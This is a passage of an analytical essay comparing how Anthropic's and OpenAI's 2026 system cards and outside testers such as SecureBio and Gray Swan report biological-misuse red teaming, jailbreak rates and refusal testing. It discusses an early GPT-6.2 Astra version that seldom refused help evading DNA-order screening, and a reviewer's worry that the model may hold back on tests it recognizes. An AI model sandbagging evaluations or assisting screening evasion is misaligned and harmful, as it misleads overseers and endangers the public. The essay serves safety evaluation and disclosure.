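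A developer can comply with both laws without telling the public how many attacks its testers tried or how many succeeded.

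## How do two recent system cards answer these questions?

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies published system cards that cover biological misuse, meaning the use of a model to develop or spread something like a dangerous virus. The answers below come from the following documents and not from the full cards:

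- For Anthropic, the launch page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the parts of the card that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).
- For OpenAI, the contents list of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and the parts of the card covered by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) and by Stephen Turner in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).
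- Also for OpenAI, results from two outside testers: SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

Either card may answer a question that these documents leave open.

### Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, as were the 5.1 versions. Anyone can use Fable, while organizations doing security or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's biology exercise used Mythos, so the results show what the model can do, not how well Fable's safeguards work.

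In the exercise that Mowshowitz quotes, 16 participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 on one about rare earths. Graders scored the participants' reports. A team of phage experts got the best overall score, but no report to date has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for submissions made with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 phage participants and 14 of the 16 rare-earth participants said it would have been impossible for them to finish the task in 16 hours without Mythos.

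The feasibility score is the most reassuring of these figures, but a harm of this size needs only one good team. If the participants worked in pairs and each pair submitted one report, there were 16 reports. Even with no score above 3 in 16 independent reports, up to 17% of similar teams could do better, by the same formula that gave the bound on mail leaks.

The other figures suggest that Mythos helps a lot. Sixteen hours is two working days, so if the graders are right, the model made the work about seven times as fast. But the graders' figure is an estimate and the participants' answers are opinions, so neither measures uplift. The samples are also small. Even if the 16 phage participants answered independently, 13 out of 16 is compatible with a true share from 54% to 96%, and teammates probably influenced one another. The rise from 8.4 days to 15 could mean that Mythos gives more help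 than Opus 5.5 or that this year's teams attempted more.

Anthropic also reports that Mythos cited literature that was only loosely relevant and overestimated how novel small variations on existing work were. The teams reported significant operational problems too, which Anthropic attributes to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model. This makes the low feasibility scores a little less reassuring, because better software around the same model might raise them.

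Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, the second of its thresholds for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what higher number would have met the threshold. He also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability ahead of time. His first complaint matters more to readers. If Anthropic had set the threshold at, say, a feasibility score of 5 before the exercise, a highest score of 3 would be a clear pass. Without such a number, readers have to trust Anthropic's judgment of what 3 means.

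A result for Fable would also need a date, because its safeguards can change while the model stays the same. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the earlier Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they caught too many harmless requests. Anthropic kept blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. If the old safeguards stopped 1,000 requests a day, the new ones would stop about 150. Letting the other 850 through would be a clear improvement if they were all harmless, such as homework questions, but worrying if even a few were not.

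### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, which is below Critical. The table of contents in OpenAI's system card lists the tests for the High and Critical thresholds under separate headings and puts "additional informational assessments" under a third, so readers can see which results were meant to inform each decision.

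Several of the tests that Turner quotes are exploratory. In one, Bio-Probe, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have read the answers during training. However, 21 results is a small sample, and results from the same laboratory may be easy or hard for the same reasons. In another test, EUREKA-Bench, the model invents methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. OpenAI grades each method's accuracy separately from its novelty, since an original method that doesn't work is of little use to an attacker.

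An outside group, Sequitur Research, tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out by itself. The workflow involved modifying the DNA of three harmless organisms. As with the novices in the virus-building trial, success on a simulated task may not carry over to a real laboratory.

These three tests measure how much damage a failed safeguard might allow, so they aren't red teaming in the sense of attacking a safeguard. Mowshowitz reports that scores on the High-level tests fell slightly from earlier models, with a little progress on the Critical-level ones. He worries that the model may be holding back, since OpenAI found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognizes tests than it had in GPT-6 Astra. The small drop could also be noise or a real loss of ability, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

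### SecureBio's finding

SecureBio, which evaluates AI models for biological risk, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26. SecureBio had several versions built on the same underlying model. One had OpenAI's biological classifiers (filters that look for dangerous biology) switched off, one had no biological safeguards, and others had the full safeguards of the public product.

One of its tests measures whether an AI agent can help someone get past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders to catch dangerous sequences. With the classifiers off, pre-release versions of earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request, but the first pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. That version sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio points out that the help could still transfer to a harmful sequence.

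The model was also capable enough for those missing refusals to matter. The version without any biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the same test, slightly below the 72.8% for the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra.

SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions on November 6. The updated model refused every request with the classifiers off. SecureBio sent OpenAI its final report on November 13, four days before the public release.

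The versions with full safeguards refused 100% of the requests both before and after the repair, because the classifiers blocked them. Someone who tested only the finished product would not have learned that one layer of protection had been nearly absent. That layer matters because attackers may find a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers, and because OpenAI can switch the classifiers off for trusted customers, whose accounts an attacker might take over.

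The 2.1% also makes the later 100% more convincing, because the early version served as a positive control. The test can't show whether the repaired model would refuse disguised requests, or whether it now refuses legitimate researchers more often. Another SecureBio test, BioTIER, is better suited to the second question because it covers both hazardous and harmless biology questions.

By the rule of three, a model with a perfect score on 100 independent requests could still comply with up to about 3% of similar ones. In September OpenAI added a caution about alignment tests to its card for GPT-6 Astra: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The caution applies equally here.

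Scores on SecureBio's knowledge tests depend on how refusals are counted. The version with classifiers off scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, against 21.6% for human experts. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of this score. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 48 of the other 80 right. Its score is 60% if the refusals are left out, 48% if they count as wrong, and 68% if they count as correct. OpenAI counted refusals as correct in its cautious estimate for GPT-6 Astra. All three methods are defensible, but a reader who compares scores from different methods may see a change in ability where there is none.

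### How the card's summary compares

In the highlights that Mowshowitz reproduces from the card, OpenAI says it adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". OpenAI deserves credit for putting this near the top of the document, but a reader can't tell from that line alone how far resistance fell, for which subjects, or how much of it the adjustment restored. Mowshowitz describes the problem as partly mitigated.

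SecureBio gives the figures before and after the repair, the dates, and the state of the safeguards in each case. But it may be describing a different problem from a loss of jailbreak resistance, which means that disguised requests work more often. SecureBio found that the model seldom refused on this task at all once the filters were off. OpenAI may have adjusted the boundaries to address both problems or only the loss of jailbreak resistance. A sentence in the highlights linking the adjustment to particular findings would have settled this.

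SecureBio, the outside tester, published its account on December 2, fifteen days after the release. Until then, people deciding whether to rely on the new model could read OpenAI's account but not SecureBio's.

SecureBio had 15 weekdays between getting access and delivering the final report, and it had the updated versions for no more than six of them. The total is less than the 20 business days in the European code, but SecureBio still found its most important result in the first week because it had the right version.

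OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full abilities, but SecureBio chose its own methods. Under its published principles, SecureBio accepts payment for only some assessments, never lets payment depend on the results, and discloses the funding in its public reports. It also promises to say publicly when its access was too limited to judge something relevant.

Gray Swan, which runs public red-teaming competitions and tests new models with the attacks they produce, provides a second outside view. Its tracker lists a 1.4% chance of a break for GPT-6.2 Astra on attacks seeking help with chemical weapons. This figure is clearly defined as the chance within one attempt, and the attacks include both single messages and longer conversations. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, someone who made 50 would have a 51% chance of at least one success. Gray Swan also advertises 8.5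 million red-teaming conversations, but that total covers the whole project and can't be used to work out the uncertainty in the 1.4%.

### The answers side by side

In the table, "answered" and "partly answered" mean that the documents listed at the start answer the question fully or in part, and "open" means that they don't answer it. The table doesn't use "withheld with a reason" or "not stated", because applying either label would require reading the full card. Even a "not stated" label would not show that a test wasn't done, because a company may run a careful test and leave it out of its card.

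| Question | Anthropic's card | OpenAI's card | SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Partly answered: informs the CB-2 decision, with no clear score that would cross the threshold | Partly answered: separate tests for High and Critical, pass marks open | Answered: to assess biological abilities and safeguards |
| Version tested | Partly answered: Mythos 5.2, exact safeguards open | Partly answered: GPT-6.2 Astra, safeguards in each test open | Answered: one underlying model with classifiers off, no biological safeguards, or full safeguards |
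| Attacker assumed | Open: some participants were phage experts, but it is unclear whom they stood for | Open: the card has a section on biological threat models | Partly answered: someone who jailbreaks the classifiers or has trusted access |
| Testers and access | Partly answered: 16 participants in each of two scenarios | Partly answered: names Sequitur Research; seven academics supplied data | Answered: SecureBio's own staff, including virologists, from October 26 |
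| Coverage | Partly answered: two scenarios | Partly answered: prediction, new methods, simulated laboratory work | Partly answered: five knowledge tests, two agent tasks, a refusal test and expert questioning |
| Counting | Partly answered: feasibility out of 10, and working days saved | Open for jailbreaks | Partly answered: share of requests refused, number of requests open |
| Null results | Open | Open | Partly answered: the test caught a version that seldom refused |
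| Follow-up | Open | Partly answered: changed refusal boundaries after jailbreak resistance fell | Answered: the updated version refused every request |

The last column is fuller than the others because an outside tester published its own account. The extra detail shouldn't count in favor of OpenAI's card or against Anthropic, which may have had similar work done on Fable. Both cards also cover tests by AISI, and Anthropic's includes a report by METR on Mythos 5.2, but these appear outside the biology sections.

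The two middle columns are too incomplete to show which company reports more, let alone which model is safer. Anthropic's figures describe what people produced with Mythos, while the best figures for GPT-6.2 Astra describe how often it refused. A model could do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

### Rewriting two safety statements

On its launch page, Anthropic writes that Fable has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards to guard against misuse", and that these allow the company to offer it to everyone. The biology results above support a narrower statement, and one that is mostly about Mythos:

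*Fable 5.2 is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter biology safeguards. In an exercise with 16 participants in each of two scenarios, no report made with Mythos 5.2 scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Most participants said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without it. The exercise did not measure how hard it is to get past Fable's safeguards.*

The word "strong" is gone because it needs support from a result against a stated attacker, such as how many hours experts took to break the safeguards. The reference to everyone is also gone because a decision to release a model to the public depends on how well the safeguards hold up and how much harm a failure would cause, and the exercise addresses only the potential harm.

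OpenAI's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes from the card, is that the company applied "our strongest safeguards yet" to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. This could mean that OpenAI used more protective measures than before, including monitoring and internal security, which may well be true. It could also mean that the safeguards are harder to defeat, and the reported evidence doesn't establish that. On SecureBio's test, the repaired model refused 100% of requests, but so had earlier models, so the result shows recovery to the old level and can't show an improvement on it. OpenAI also saw jailbreak resistance fall during development. For Astra and biology, the evidence supports this:

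*With its full safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request in an outside test about evading DNA-order screening. With the biological classifiers off, an early version refused 2.1% and the updated version refused all of them. We also changed how the model handles high-risk requests after its resistance to jailbreaks fell. These results do not show that it is harder to jailbreak than our earlier models.*

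Both rewritten statements keep the favorable result, name the version that produced it, and leave out any comparison or level of protection that nobody has demonstrated. Both cards also have sections on safeguards that go beyond the results used here, and figures from those sections could justify a stronger statement for either company.
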